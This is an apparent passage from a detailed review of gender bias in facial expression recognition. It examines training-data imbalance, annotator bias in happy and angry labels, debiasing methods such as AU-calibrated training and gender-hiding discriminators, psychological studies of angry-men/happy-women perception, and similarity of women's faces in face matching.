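Suppose a change to the filters would lower women's average penalty by 0.10 but raise men's by 0.07. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall average would fall by 0.015, so training would favour the change. With 37.8% women, it would rise by about 0.006, so training would work against the change, and the network would end up with filters that suit men's faces better.

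Having fewer training pictures of women could lower accuracy on their faces if what works on men's faces conflicts with what works on women's. If a smile looks much the same on both, a picture of a smiling man also helps the network recognise a smiling woman, and the proportions matter little. A shortage could also do harm without any conflict, because a smaller set of pictures covers fewer ages, hairstyles and lighting conditions. But the pooled datasets contain about 150,000 training pictures of women, so a lack of variety seems unlikely to be a problem except for rare expressions.

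The number of pictures is also a poor guide to accuracy across expressions. The pooled data has about two thirds more pictures of sadness than of surprise, but all seven models that Hosseini and colleagues tested recognised surprise more often than sadness. Some expressions are easier to learn than others, and the same could be true of men's and women's versions of one expression.

### How a shortage of angry women could lower accuracy

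Stereotypical imbalance can do harm in another way, because it makes gender itself a useful clue to the label. Consider a face that could be either angry or neutral. For a network that has learned the statistics of its training pictures well, the odds are

Odds of anger = strength of the facial evidence × (angry pictures ÷ neutral pictures, for that gender)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the visible features are in angry faces than in neutral ones. In the pooled counts, there are 0.35 angry pictures for every neutral picture among men, but only 0.16 among women. Suppose a slightly lowered brow is four times as common in angry faces as in neutral ones, in both men and women. Multiplying these ratios by four gives odds of anger of 1.4 for a man with a slightly lowered brow (a probability of 58%) and 0.64 for a woman (39%). The network would label the man angry and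 the woman neutral, although they made the same movement.

A very clear expression would overcome the difference. If the evidence were twenty times as common in angry faces as in other faces, the probability of anger would be 87% for the man and 76% for the woman, and the network would label both angry. The imbalance should therefore cause errors mainly on faces with weak or ambiguous expressions.

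Using gender in this way lowers the average penalty in training, because women with slightly lowered brows are labeled "neutral" more often in those pictures. It can also raise overall accuracy on a test set with the same mix of expressions, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy may see an improvement.

This mechanism predicts that software will miss anger more often in women than in men and recognise smiles more often. It does not predict lower accuracy on women overall. The predicted pattern would fit the large gaps for happiness and anger that Hosseini and colleagues found, if the software recognised happiness better in women and anger better in men. It would also explain why average accuracy can be nearly equal for women and men.

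### Removing only the angry women

In their 2022 study, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested the effect of skewing the gender balance of a single expression. They first drew a subset of FER+ in which each expression was half women and half men. They then removed women or men from either the angry or the happy faces, in steps of 20%, and adjusted the other expressions to keep the overall mix of expressions the same. They trained a simple convolutional network on each version ten times, drawing new pictures each time. The table shows the average detection rates for the most extreme versions and for a balanced set of the same size, about 9,500 pictures.

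| Training set | Anger, men | Anger, women | Happiness, men | Happiness, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 76.3% | 73.2% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| No angry women | 81.3% | 51.9% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| No angry men | 55.9% | 76.0% | 89.8% | 88.0% |
| No happy women | 74.4% | 74.5% | 89.1% | 78.0% |
| No happy men | 74.2% | 67.7% | 72.9% | 87.9% |

Without angry women in the training data, the network's recognition rate for anger was 29 points lower for women than for men. It still recognised about half of the angry women, so a good deal of what it learned from angry men carried over. Removing the happy men also lowered recognition of women's anger, by about 5 points, even though the angry faces were still balanced between women and men. This would be expected if the network had learned to associate women with smiling.

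Small gender imbalances seemed harmless. For anger, the gender gap stayed close to its level in the balanced set as long as women made up about 44% to 56% of the angry faces. For happiness, the range was about 38% to 62%. In the original FER+, women make up 36.3% of the angry faces, which is outside the range, and 61.3% of the happy faces, which is just inside it.

### Which imbalance matters more?

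The 2024 study compared the two kinds of imbalance directly, using many more pictures. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues again began with a set in which women made up half the pictures of each expression, this time drawn from AffectNet, and created 88 training sets of about 117,000 pictures each. In 11 of these, the share of women was the same for every expression and varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. In the other 77, the share varied in the same steps for one expression at a time and stayed at 50% for the other six. They trained a ResNet50, a larger version of ResNet-18, on each set, repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results.

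Removing all women from the training data had a surprisingly small effect. Averaged over the seven expressions, the detection rate was 6 points lower for women than for men, and when the training data contained no men, it was 7 points lower for men than for women. Anger was the main exception. A network trained without women recognised anger 24 points less often in women than in men, but a network trained without men recognised men's anger almost as well as before.

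Skewing the gender balance of one expression had a much larger effect on recognition of that expression. Without training pictures of angry women, the network recognised anger 44 points less often in women than in men, and without pictures of angry men, it recognised anger 47 points less often in men than in women. For neutral faces, the gaps reached 69 points against women and 76 against men. Most of each gap came from a fall in recognition for the underrepresented group. For anger, recognition for the other group rose by less than 10 points.

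The most telling comparison is between the training set with no women and the one with no angry women. The sets were the same size, and both had 6,962 angry men. But the second set had about 55,000 pictures of women showing other expressions, where the first had pictures of men. The anger gap was 24 points with the first set and 44 with the second. A lack of angry women can't explain the difference, because neither set had any. The network probably learned from the other pictures of women that women are not angry.

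When a gender was missing from the happiness or neutral class, both of which are large, the gaps for other expressions also shifted by up to 20 points, usually in the opposite direction. This also fits the explanation, because a network that has learned not to label women neutral will more often give them other labels, which raises the detection rate for those labels.

Cramér's V can also stay low when a small class is severely imbalanced. Removing every image of an angry woman produces a V of only about 0.24, not much above AffectNet's original 0.19, because anger is a small class. A developer who checked only V would not see that one expression had no women left. Counting women and men separately for each expression is simpler and more informative.

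Unlike the 2022 study, this one found that even small skews affected the results, and the effect grew roughly linearly between 10% and 90% women. The researchers suggest that the larger training set may be the reason, but the studies also used different networks and pictures, so we don't know which difference mattered.

### From extreme datasets to real ones

All widely used datasets include some women, so the figures for the extreme sets overstate the effect in practice. If the average gap changes linearly with the share of women, training on a set with 37.8% women instead of a balanced one would lower women's detection rates relative to men's by only 1 or 2 points. Differences between test sets could easily hide an effect that small.

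The same rough method gives a much larger effect for anger. If women make up 28.1% of angry faces, as in AffectNet, a straight line between the two extreme results gives an anger gap of about 18 points in men's favour. If they make up 17%, as in the pooled data, the gap is about 28 points. Hosseini and colleagues measured anger gaps of 4.6 to 15.4 points, so this method probably overestimates the effect. Real datasets are skewed in several expressions at once, the networks differ, and errors in the gender labels shrink measured gaps. Still, the calculation suggests that the stereotypical imbalance in ordinary datasets is large enough to produce gaps of the size researchers observe.

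FairFace assigned the gender labels in these experiments, and its reported accuracy is between 92% and 98%. If 2% to 8% of the faces it labelled male were women's, the training set "without women" contained between about 2,300 and 9,400 pictures of women. Those pictures could have helped the network and made representational imbalance look less harmful than it is. The test set is also fairly small. It has 3,488 pictures, or about 250 for each combination of gender and expression, so chance could produce a gap of up to about 9 points for a single expression. The gaps for anger are far larger than that, but many of the others are not.

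In *Biased Heritage*, the 2025 follow-up, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues extended the method to race and compared several measures of imbalance in the data with several measures of unfairness in the trained networks. Stereotypical imbalance again had the stronger effect, even more so when several expressions were skewed at once, as is normal in web datasets. They caution that the available fairness measures respond more readily to stereotypical imbalance and so may miss effects of representational imbalance.

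### Training on only men or only women

Domnich and Anbarjafari tested the most extreme form of representational imbalance, on a much smaller scale. Their database contains 600 videos of 50 people, 18 women and 32 men. Each person showed six emotions, once genuinely and once as a fake. They merged anger, disgust and contempt into one class called "upset", because the networks had trouble telling them apart. They randomly chose five women and five men for the test, which left 13 women and 27 men for training and validation.

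The researchers trained each of six network designs separately on everyone, on only the women and on only the men, for a total of 18 networks. The table gives class-wise accuracy, calculated from the researchers' published detection rates and averaged over the six designs.

| Training data | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.7% | 63.3% |
| Women only | 56.7% | 51.7% |
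| Men only | 57.1% | 60.4% |

Domnich and Anbarjafari found that networks trained on both men and women did better on women, although only about a third of the people available for training were women. If the share of pictures determined which group scored higher, men should have scored higher. The results for women also varied more than those for men.

The results for networks trained only on women are harder to interpret. Domnich and Anbarjafari write that these networks unexpectedly did better on men, but the detection rates in their appendix are 5 points higher for women. Several appendix tables have the wrong caption, so this reading depends on the order of the tables, though the accuracy figures support the same conclusion. Those accuracy figures look higher than the ones above (85.8% for women and 81.7% for men after training on everyone) because each emotion is scored as a yes-or-no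 question. A network that never chose "sad" would still score 75% on sadness by that measure.

The test is too small to decide much. The published rates imply ten clips for each emotion and gender, or 40 clips of women and 40 of men. Even if every clip were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between men's and women's scores would be about 20 points, more than twice the 8-point gap. The clips are not independent, because they show only five women and five men. One woman with unusually faint expressions could lower the women's score by 10 points or more. Using six networks does not help, because all six were tested on the same ten people.

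In the study, adding the men to the women's training data raised accuracy on women by 15 points, which hints that expressions carry over from one gender to the other. That fits the AffectNet result that a network trained on men alone can recognise most women's expressions. But the study merged anger with disgust and contempt, so it can't show whether the networks missed women's anger in particular.

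### Equal shares in face matching

Face-matching research provides a more thorough test of whether training on equal numbers of men and women leads to equal accuracy. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 face-matching networks, one for each combination of two training collections, three loss functions and seven mixtures of men and women. Five of the mixtures had the same number of people and pictures, but the share of women ranged from 0% to 100%.

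They measured the share of same-person pairs that a network accepted when it allowed one false match in 100,000 pairs of different people. The table shows the results for white people in the MORPH test dataset, with the most accurate combination of training collection and penalty formula.

| Women in the training data | Men matched correctly | Women matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
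| 25% | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| 75% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| 100% | 90.9% | 97.7% |

With equal shares of women and men, the network was still 1.8 points less accurate on women. The gap was smallest, at 1.0 point, with 75% women, and this mixture also had the smallest gap in the other three tests of the same combination. (According to the paper's abstract, more male pictures minimise the gap, but according to its results and conclusion, more female pictures do.) Most of the narrowing between 50% and 75% women came from lower accuracy on men, so women benefited little.

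Albiero and colleagues also made larger balanced sets by keeping all the women in each collection and removing surplus men. Networks trained on these sets were still more accurate on men in 22 of 24 comparisons. With the best combination, putting the surplus men back raised accuracy on the white women in MORPH from 99.1% to 99.4%. Adding pictures of men can therefore help a network match women, at least when the number of women stays the same.

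These results show that equal training data do not always produce equal accuracy on faces. We can't use them to predict the size of the gap in emotion recognition after balancing, because whatever makes women's faces harder to match may not make their expressions harder to read. Training data for face matching are also labeled by identity, not expression, so they can't have a shortage of women labeled angry. Face-matching results therefore provide evidence about representational imbalance but almost none about stereotypical imbalance, which appears to matter more for emotion recognition.

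### What balancing achieves

The 2022 study gives more direct evidence about emotion recognition. Its balanced networks learned from equal numbers of men and women for every expression, but their class-wise accuracy was still 71.0% for men and 68.4% for women. Accuracy on happiness was almost equal. The gap came largely from disgust and fear, which the networks recognised 8 and 7.5 points less often in women.

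Both are rare expressions, and the published percentages suggest that the test set had only about 16 disgusted men and 15 disgusted women. The remaining gap of 2.6 points could be due to chance, or to something that balancing doesn't change, such as the labels or the faces. Balancing had a clearer benefit for anger, where it left a gap of 3 points in men's favour, compared with 29 when the training data had no angry women.

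Balancing a dataset means discarding pictures or finding new ones. To balance AffectNet, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues had to drop about 48,000 of its 283,000 training pictures, including 61% of those showing angry men. They suggest that future work could concentrate on the most skewed expressions instead of the whole dataset. This seems sensible because equalizing the total numbers of men and women could leave the angry faces as skewed as before.

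Removing pictures to balance a dataset does not necessarily make a network less accurate overall. In the 2025 experiments, training on skewed data made networks both less fair and less accurate than training on balanced data did, although developers often assume that they must give up some accuracy to gain fairness. The experiments did not test whether a smaller balanced set is better than a larger skewed one, which a developer needs to know before discarding thousands of pictures of angry men.

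### Hiding gender from the network

Another approach keeps all the pictures and tries to stop the network from using gender as a clue. The disentangled network that Xu and colleagues tested was an early example. *Balancing the Scales* (Rizvi, Seth and Narang, 2024) presents a different version. An encoder first compresses each face into a list of numbers. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict the person's gender from the list, while the encoder learns to make it fail. A third network learns to rebuild the picture from the same numbers, so that the encoder can't succeed by discarding everything. Finally, a classifier learns to recognise expressions from the numbers alone.

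If this works perfectly, the classifier can no longer treat a lowered brow differently on a man and on a woman, because it has no information about gender. In practice, some information about gender may be impossible to separate from information about expression.

On RAF-DB, the method reached a class-wise accuracy of 76.3% for men and 76.0% for women. Five other methods in the same comparison scored 71% to 72% on men and 74% to 76% on women, a gap of 3 or 4 points in women's favour. On CelebA, where the task was only to detect smiles, Xu and colleagues' disentangled network had scored 91.9% for men and 93.6% for women. Rizvi and colleagues reached 93.4% and 94.5%, which raised accuracy for both groups and narrowed the gap in women's favour from 1.7 points to 1.1.

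Rizvi and colleagues also trained their system without the discriminator. Average accuracy on RAF-DB hardly changed, but the fairness ratio for gender fell to 91.4%, which corresponds to a gap of about 7 points. They don't state which gender had the lower accuracy. The discriminator therefore seems to reduce the gap. However, the plain network that Xu and colleagues trained on RAF-DB had a gap of less than 2 points without a discriminator, so the discriminator may have been correcting a problem that the encoder had created.

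Equal average accuracy for women and men is also weak evidence that the method solves stereotypical imbalance. Rizvi and colleagues report accuracy by expression and by gender, but not for each expression within each gender, so opposite gaps for anger and happiness could still cancel out. To find out whether hiding gender works, researchers would need to report the detection rates for angry women and angry men separately, on a test set with many more angry women than the 45 in RAF-DB's.

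## The case for skewed labels: women marked happy, men marked angry

The counts of angry women in the previous section depend on annotators' labels. Part of the stereotypical imbalance in web datasets may therefore come from annotation bias, where annotators give different emotion labels to men and women who make the same facial movement.

The main evidence for annotation bias comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021). Its results make some bias likely, especially in happy labels, but because of a weakness in the method, the bias could be much smaller than it looks.

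### A definition based on facial movements

Let Y be 1 if annotators labelled a face happy and 0 if they did not. Chen and Joo call the labels unbiased if, given the action units, they do not depend on gender. In the standard coding, a happy face combines AU6 (raised cheeks) with AU12 (raised lip corners), so the condition for happiness is

P(Y = 1 | AU6, AU12, G = f) = P(Y = 1 | AU6, AU12, G = m)

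This must hold for every combination of the two movements. Women can still have more happy labels overall if they make the movements more often, so the definition separates annotation bias from differences in the pictures themselves. For anger, Chen and Joo use AU4 (lowered brow), AU5 (raised upper eyelids), AU7 (tightened eyelids) and AU23 (tightened lips).

Chen and Joo detected the movements with OpenFace, the toolkit that Pahl and colleagues tested. They first checked it on 24,600 pictures from the EmotioNet dataset, in which experienced coders had marked the action units by hand. OpenFace's accuracy on AU6 was 0.859 for men and 0.860 for women, and on AU12 it was 0.887 and 0.885. Chance could easily produce differences this small. Chen and Joo therefore treat the detector as unbiased for these two movements and attribute any remaining gender difference in the happy labels to the annotators.

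### Laboratory labels and web labels

Chen and Joo then compared two laboratory datasets, KDEF and the Chicago Face Database (CFD), with three web datasets, ExpW, RAF-DB and AffectNet. KDEF has 980 front-view photographs of 70 people posing seven expressions each, and CFD has 1,207 photographs. The table shows how often faces with the same detected movements had a happy or angry label.

| Dataset | Happy, AU6 and AU12: men | Women | Happy, AU12 only: men | Women | Angry, AU4: men | Women |
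|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% | – | – | 40.5% | 46.5% |
| CFD (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% | 38.3% | 48.7% | 100% | 93.3% |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% | 66.3% | 77.0% | 14.5% | 12.6% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% | 82.2% | 86.8% | 29.5% | 6.1% |
| AffectNet, labelled by hand (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% | 60.8% | 72.5% | 28.7% | 11.2% |
| AffectNet, labelled by software (web) | 90.7% | 93.4% | 81.1% | 87.3% | 37.4% | 11.8% |

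In the three hand-labelled web datasets, women were about 5 to 12 percentage points more likely to be labelled happy than men with the same detected movements. Among RAF-DB faces with a lowered brow, men were nearly five times as likely as women to be labelled angry. Only the ExpW difference for a lowered brow is small enough to be due to chance. The last row covers pictures labelled by a network trained on the hand-labelled part of AffectNet. The network's labels show the same pattern, so any bias in the original labels probably spread to the other half-million or so pictures.

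Neither laboratory dataset had a statistically significant gender difference, partly because both are small. In CFD, women with only raised lip corners were labeled happy 10 percentage points more often than men, as in ExpW, but there were too few such faces to rule out chance. Chen and Joo suggest that experts vet laboratory pictures more carefully than untrained annotators label web pictures. A simpler explanation is that a laboratory label usually records the expression researchers asked for, so annotators' perceptions have little effect on it.

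Chen and Joo found no clear gender bias in the labels for other expressions, though fear and disgust each make up only about 1% of the hand-labelled AffectNet pictures. They also found that younger people were generally more likely to be labelled happy than older people with the same facial movements, but they found no systematic difference by race.

### How skewed labels create a false gap

Skewed labels can make fair software look unfair. Suppose a test set has 100 women and 100 men with matching expressions, but annotators label 60 of the women and 45 of the men happy. A detector that ignores gender labels 50 of each happy, and its choices overlap with the annotators' as much as possible.

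| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators say happy | 60 | 45 |
| Detector says happy | 50 | 50 |
| Both say happy | 50 | 45 |
| Neither says happy | 40 | 50 |
| Measured accuracy | 90% | 95% |

The detector treats both groups alike but scores 5 points lower on women. The gap is larger on equal opportunity, because the detector finds only 50 of the 60 women labeled happy (83%) but all 45 of the men labeled happy. A second detector that copied the annotators' bias would score 100% on both groups and pass every fairness test that relies on these labels. It would fail demographic parity, which doesn't use the labels.

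Skewed labels can also make a detector look less accurate on men, or equally accurate on both sexes. If the annotators had called 55 women and 40 men happy, the same detector would have scored 95% on women and 90% on men. With 54 and 46, it would have scored 96% on both. The detector appears less accurate on whichever sex has labels further from its own standard, so annotation bias fits a gender gap that changes direction between datasets at least as well as one that always favours men.

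### What trained networks inherit

Skewed training labels are a separate problem, because a network can learn the bias and apply it to new faces. To test this, Chen and Joo trained a ResNet-50 on ExpW to decide whether a face was happy. They tested it on CFD pictures, chosen so that the same share of women and men, 36.3%, were happy. The network called 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy, a difference of 5.7 percentage points.

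They then relabelled randomly chosen "unhappy" men as happy and "happy" women as unhappy in the training data, until men and women had the same share of happy labels for each combination of AU6 and AU12. A network trained on the new labels classified 36.6% of women and 36.0% of men as happy, almost eliminating the difference. However, unlike the first network, this one was also trained on equal numbers of pictures for each combination of gender and movements, so the improvement may come partly from balancing the pictures.

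A network with this bias may still be about equally accurate on women and men. Kolling, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity*, repeated the experiment with smaller training samples. Their network labeled women happy 4.6 points more often than men, but its accuracy was 93.4% on women and 93.6% on men. Compared with its errors on men, more of its errors on women were wrongly detected smiles and fewer were missed smiles.

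### Calibrating a network with action units

Changing labels by hand is crude, and Chen and Joo note that it could have legal implications because it amounts to training on falsified data. Their alternative, AU-Calibrated Facial Expression Recognition (AUC-FER), keeps the original labels and also trains the network to treat faces with the same movements alike.

During training, the method picks sets of three pictures. A and B show the same combination of action units, whatever the gender or label, while C shows a different combination. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and d is the squared distance between two lists. The added penalty is

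Triplet penalty = max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + margin)

It is zero once A is closer to B than to C by at least the margin. The network minimises

Total = expression penalty + λ × triplet penalty

where λ sets how far the network may depart from the given labels. Suppose a man and a woman make the same smile but only the woman has a happy label. The expression penalty pushes their two lists apart and the triplet penalty pulls them together, which makes it harder for the final layer to tell them apart by gender.

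Chen and Joo compared the method with four existing ones, most of which were designed to correct the mix of pictures rather than the labels. One of the four, uniform confusion, uses the same kind of penalty as the disentangled network that Xu and colleagues tested. The table shows the percentage-point difference between the shares of men and women that each network classified as happy or angry, averaged over five runs.

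| Method | Happiness, ResNet-50 | Happiness, MobileNetV2 | Anger, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.9 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| Uniform confusion | 4.6 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Gradient projection | 3.6 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Domain discriminative | 7.6 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Domain independent | 2.9 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| AUC-FER | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

AUC-FER had the smallest difference in all three tests. Its lead for happiness is fairly convincing, but for anger it beat the next method by only 0.3 points, and the standard deviation across its own runs was 3.9 points.

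The correction also lowers accuracy. When Kolling and colleagues ran the published code for happiness, AUC-FER was 90.0% accurate, compared with 92.0% for the domain-independent method and 93.5% for the uncorrected network. A developer would have to decide whether narrowing the gap between men and women by a few points is worth more mistakes overall.

### Why people might see happy women and angry men

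Psychologists have two main explanations for such a bias. One is that people hold a stereotype of women as happy and men as angry, which affects what they see or how they answer. The other is that some of the physical features people use to tell men from women also resemble expressions. Men tend to have heavier brows, thinner lips and squarer jaws, which resemble the lowered brow and compressed mouth of anger. Women tend to have rounder faces, and smiling makes the cheeks rounder.

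Becker, Kenrick and colleagues reported the seven best-known experiments in *The Confounded Nature of Angry Men and Happy Women* (2007). When they asked students to imagine an angry face, 75% imagined a man. In another experiment, students identified anger faster on men's faces and happiness faster on women's. The pattern held even for the 13 students who associated men with happiness and women with anger in a word-sorting test, so stereotypes alone don't easily explain it.

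Becker and colleagues then used computer-generated faces to control the expressions. They made nine pairs, each with a slightly more masculine and a slightly more feminine version of a face. In five pairs the feminine face had the angrier or less happy expression, yet in all nine most people judged the masculine face angrier. In the last experiment, men's clothing made a neutral face look more masculine but no angrier, whereas a lower brow ridge made it look both more masculine and angrier. A squarer jaw also made faces look angrier but not more masculine, so that result supports only part of the account.

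Emotional expression also affects which gender people see in a face. Hess, Adams and colleagues (2009) found in *Face Gender and Emotion Expression* that people were more likely to take an androgynous face for a man's when it looked angry and for a woman's when it looked happy or fearful.

Researchers have tested the stereotype account by keeping the face the same and changing only its apparent gender, and the usual pattern reversed. In *Facial appearance gender and emotion expression* (2004), people rated women as angrier and men as happier once the faces were matched for cues of dominance and friendliness. Steephen, Mehta and Bapi (2018), in *Do We Expect Women to Look Happier Than They Are?*, got the same result for happiness with androgynous virtual faces. They argue that people learn to discount part of a woman's apparent happiness because feminine features exaggerate it. Chen and Joo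 cite this paper for the premise that women look happier than men when their smiles are equally strong, but in its experiment men looked happier.

Expectations can also make people more likely to see women as happy and men as angry. *Stereotypes and Structure in the Interaction between Facial Emotional Expression and Sex Characteristics* (Craig and Lee, 2020) reviews experiments in which people recognised happiness faster than sadness on women's faces but not on men's. Sadness has no clear physical link with masculinity, so a more positive view of women is a likelier explanation than facial structure. The paper also describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose which of two faces, blurred with random visual noise, looked more male or female. Other people rated the average of the "male" choices as angrier and the average of the "female" choices as happier.

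Craig and Lee conclude that both mechanisms contribute. Fitousi (2021) reached the same conclusion in *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces* by statistically separating perceptual bias, where a man's face looks angrier, from decisional bias, where it looks no angrier but people need less evidence to call it angry.

The effect is probably largest for ambiguous faces. *Symmetrical and Asymmetrical Interactions between Facial Expressions and Gender Information* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used clear expressions that raters had judged equally strong. Accuracy was 92% for angry women and 94% for angry men, a much smaller difference than in the web labels for a lowered brow. But *What's in a Face?* (Harris, Hayes-Skelton and Ciaramitaro, 2016) blended happy and angry pictures, and found that a man's face had to contain more of the happy picture than a woman's before people saw it as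 neutral. Annotators of web pictures see many such ambiguous faces.

The remedy depends on the cause. Warning annotators about stereotypes might reduce a decisional bias, but it would do little if men's brows look lowered. Comparing each picture with a neutral one of the same person would help in that case, because a heavy brow appears in both. However, web datasets rarely include such a picture.

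### Can the action-unit detector settle the question?

Chen and Joo's argument depends on the detector, and equal accuracy for men and women is not enough to support it, because women in web pictures may really smile more. According to Scientific American, research by McDuff and colleagues found that women smile more than men. The EmotioNet check also suggests this, since OpenFace correctly found raised lip corners in about 28% of the men's pictures and 37% of the women's. These shares are calculated from the published F1-scores for AU12 (0.830 for men and 0.866 for women) as F1 × e ÷ (2 × (1 − F1)), where e is the share of pictures that the detector got wrong.

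Suppose, using invented numbers chosen to come close to those results, that 33% of men and 45% of women really raise their lip corners. For both genders, the detector finds 82% of these movements and wrongly reports one on 8% of the other faces. Among the faces where it reports the movement, 83% of the men and 89% of the women are really making it. Unbiased annotators who label exactly the faces with truly raised lip corners as happy would then give that label to 6 percentage points more of these women than men. In the hand-labelled web datasets, the difference among faces with a detected AU12 was 7 to 9 points.

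Much of the apparent annotation bias could therefore come from a detector that makes the same errors at the same rates for both genders. This would also explain why the bias nearly disappears in laboratory datasets, where men and women pose the same expressions equally often. Detector error probably isn't the whole explanation, at least for RAF-DB, because the same arithmetic predicts a 5-point difference among faces with no detected AU12, but the dataset shows none. Chen and Joo also report that gender still mattered when they used the measured strength of each movement instead of its presence or absence, though those measurements contain errors too.

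The evidence on anger is weaker. Chen and Joo compared faces on one movement at a time, because the four movements that define anger can combine in 16 ways and many combinations were too rare to compare. Men with a lowered brow may also tighten their lips more often than women with a lowered brow, which would give annotators a good reason to call them angry. EmotioNet has no labels for two of the four movements, AU7 and AU23, so nobody checked the detector on them.

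OpenFace detected AU4, the lowered brow, less accurately on men (0.854) than on women (0.928). Chen and Joo removed this difference by setting a separate threshold for each gender, which lowered accuracy on women to 0.855 and doubled the errors. If most of the new errors were false alarms, many of the women counted as having a lowered brow did not have one, and annotators were right not to call them angry.

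Other tests have found gender differences in action-unit detectors. Pahl and colleagues found that OpenFace did better on men for AU4 and AU6. Deuschel, Finzel and Rieger (2020), in *Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions*, found bias in their own detector but could not attribute the lower performance solely to gender and skin colour. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Generalizable and Fair Facial Action Unit Detection* (2024) compares ways of adapting a detector to new pictures. One of them improved detection but made it less fair between men and women. A detector could mistake a heavy brow for a lowered one, much as people do, because the two look similar in a photograph.

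Kolling and colleagues' results are the most direct challenge to the view that annotators cause the bias. They replaced the human labels in ExpW with labels from a fixed rule, which labeled a face happy only if software detected all the required facial movements. The rule ignored gender, but a network trained on its labels still labeled women happy 5.2 points more often than men, compared with 4.6 points for a network trained on the human labels. The published shares imply that the rule labeled 29% of women and 24% of men in ExpW happy, compared with 39% and 30% in the human labels. More than half of the 9-point gap in the human labels therefore remained without human judgment, either because women smiled more or because the detector was biased.

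A looser rule, which chose the expression closest to the detected movements, reduced the difference to about 1 point. But accuracy fell to 82–83%, so the network may have become fairer partly by getting worse at recognising happiness. Combining networks trained on the human, strict and loose labels worked better, with 90.5% accuracy and a difference of 0.6 points. But Kolling and colleagues chose the combination based on its results on the test pictures, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

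Even a perfect detector of facial movements could not determine the correct emotion label. In ExpW, annotators labelled about a fifth of faces happy when the software detected neither AU6 nor AU12. Some of these cases are detector errors, but annotators may also notice the strength of a movement, other parts of the face or the background. The problem is greater for anger, which had no reliable and specific set of movements in the study of professional actors. Two people can lower their brows, one in anger and one in concentration, and it would not be a mistake to label them differently.

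A more direct test would compare the labels with what people say they felt. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) includes this comparison for 1,001 written sentences whose writers had named their own emotion. After the emotion word was removed, five annotators labelled each sentence, and 27.8% of their labels were wrong for men's sentences, compared with 23.6% for women's. That bias disadvantages men and may not carry over to faces. Nobody can make the same comparison for RAF-DB or AffectNet, because they do not record what people felt.

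## The case for facial similarity: are women's faces more alike, and would it matter?

Data imbalance and annotation bias are problems with the training pictures and their labels, but some researchers look for an explanation in the faces themselves. If women's faces differ less from one another than men's do, software may confuse one woman with another more easily.

The evidence that women's faces are more alike comes from face matching, where pairs of different women usually receive higher similarity scores than pairs of different men. The faces themselves may not be the reason for the higher scores, because measurements of facial shape find only a slight difference in variety between women and men. If women's faces are more alike, that would probably reduce errors in emotion recognition slightly, so lower accuracy on women's faces would need another cause.

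### Similarity scores in face matching

Albiero and colleagues (2020) tested ArcFace, an open face-matching network, on four datasets of African-American, white and Asian faces. In all four, pairs of different women tended to get higher similarity scores than pairs of different men. In the three datasets with controlled photographs, a threshold that produced one false match per 100,000 pairs of men produced about one per 10,000 pairs of women, roughly ten times the rate.

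Women smiled more often than men in these photographs, but smiling doesn't explain the scores. The pattern remained when the researchers kept only faces that two commercial programs rated as neutral.

Newer face-matching systems show the same difference. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested a commercial system on photographs from the FairFace collection and found that the false match rate for women was 2.5 times the rate for men. Six open systems were tested on another collection, with 25 pictures each of 800 people, and their false match rates for women were 1.7 to 2.7 times those for men. But Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, cite a study of 363 people in which white women over 40 had fewer false matches than white men over 40.

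Ratios like these make the faces sound more alike than they are, because false matches come from the highest similarity scores. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (Albiero and Bowyer, 2020) reports that, among white people in the MORPH dataset, pairs of different women scored on average 0.27 standard deviations higher than pairs of different men. Among African-Americans, the difference was 0.46. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen pair of women would outscore a randomly chosen pair of men about 57% of the time in the first group and 63% in the second. But at a threshold that lets through one in 100,000 pairs of men, the same differences would multiply false matches among women by about three in the first group and seven in the second.

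Emotion recognition does not depend on such rare scores. It makes errors on a large share of ordinary faces, so a small difference in average similarity would not be magnified in the same way.

### The clustering experiment

In the 2021 study, Albiero and colleagues looked more closely at how similar different people's faces are. For each person, they used the picture in which the most of the face was visible and blacked out the area around the face. They included equal numbers of women and men: 2,798 of each for white people in MORPH, 5,929 for African-Americans in MORPH and 4,116 for Asian-Celeb, a collection of celebrity pictures from the web.

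A face-matching network turned each picture into 512 numbers. Every person began as a separate cluster, and a program merged the closest clusters until one remained. It used complete linkage, which treats the distance between two clusters as the distance between their two most different members. At each distance, the researchers counted how many clusters were left.

In both MORPH groups, women's faces merged into clusters at smaller distances than men's. The difference was larger for African-Americans, who also had the larger gender gap in false matches. In Asian-Celeb, ArcFace gave women and men similar false match rates and similar clusters. With a network trained on equal numbers of men and women, women in Asian-Celeb had slightly fewer false matches than men, and men's faces merged at slightly smaller distances.

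The experiment is less independent of the similarity scores than it may appear. If the network's lists of numbers all have the same length, in the geometric sense, and we set that length to 1, then

Distance² = 2 − 2 × similarity score

Pairs with high scores are therefore a small distance apart, so a group with higher scores will usually cluster sooner. The experiment describes the same scores in another way, so we can't tell from it whether women's faces are more alike or the network has learned fewer of the details that distinguish them.

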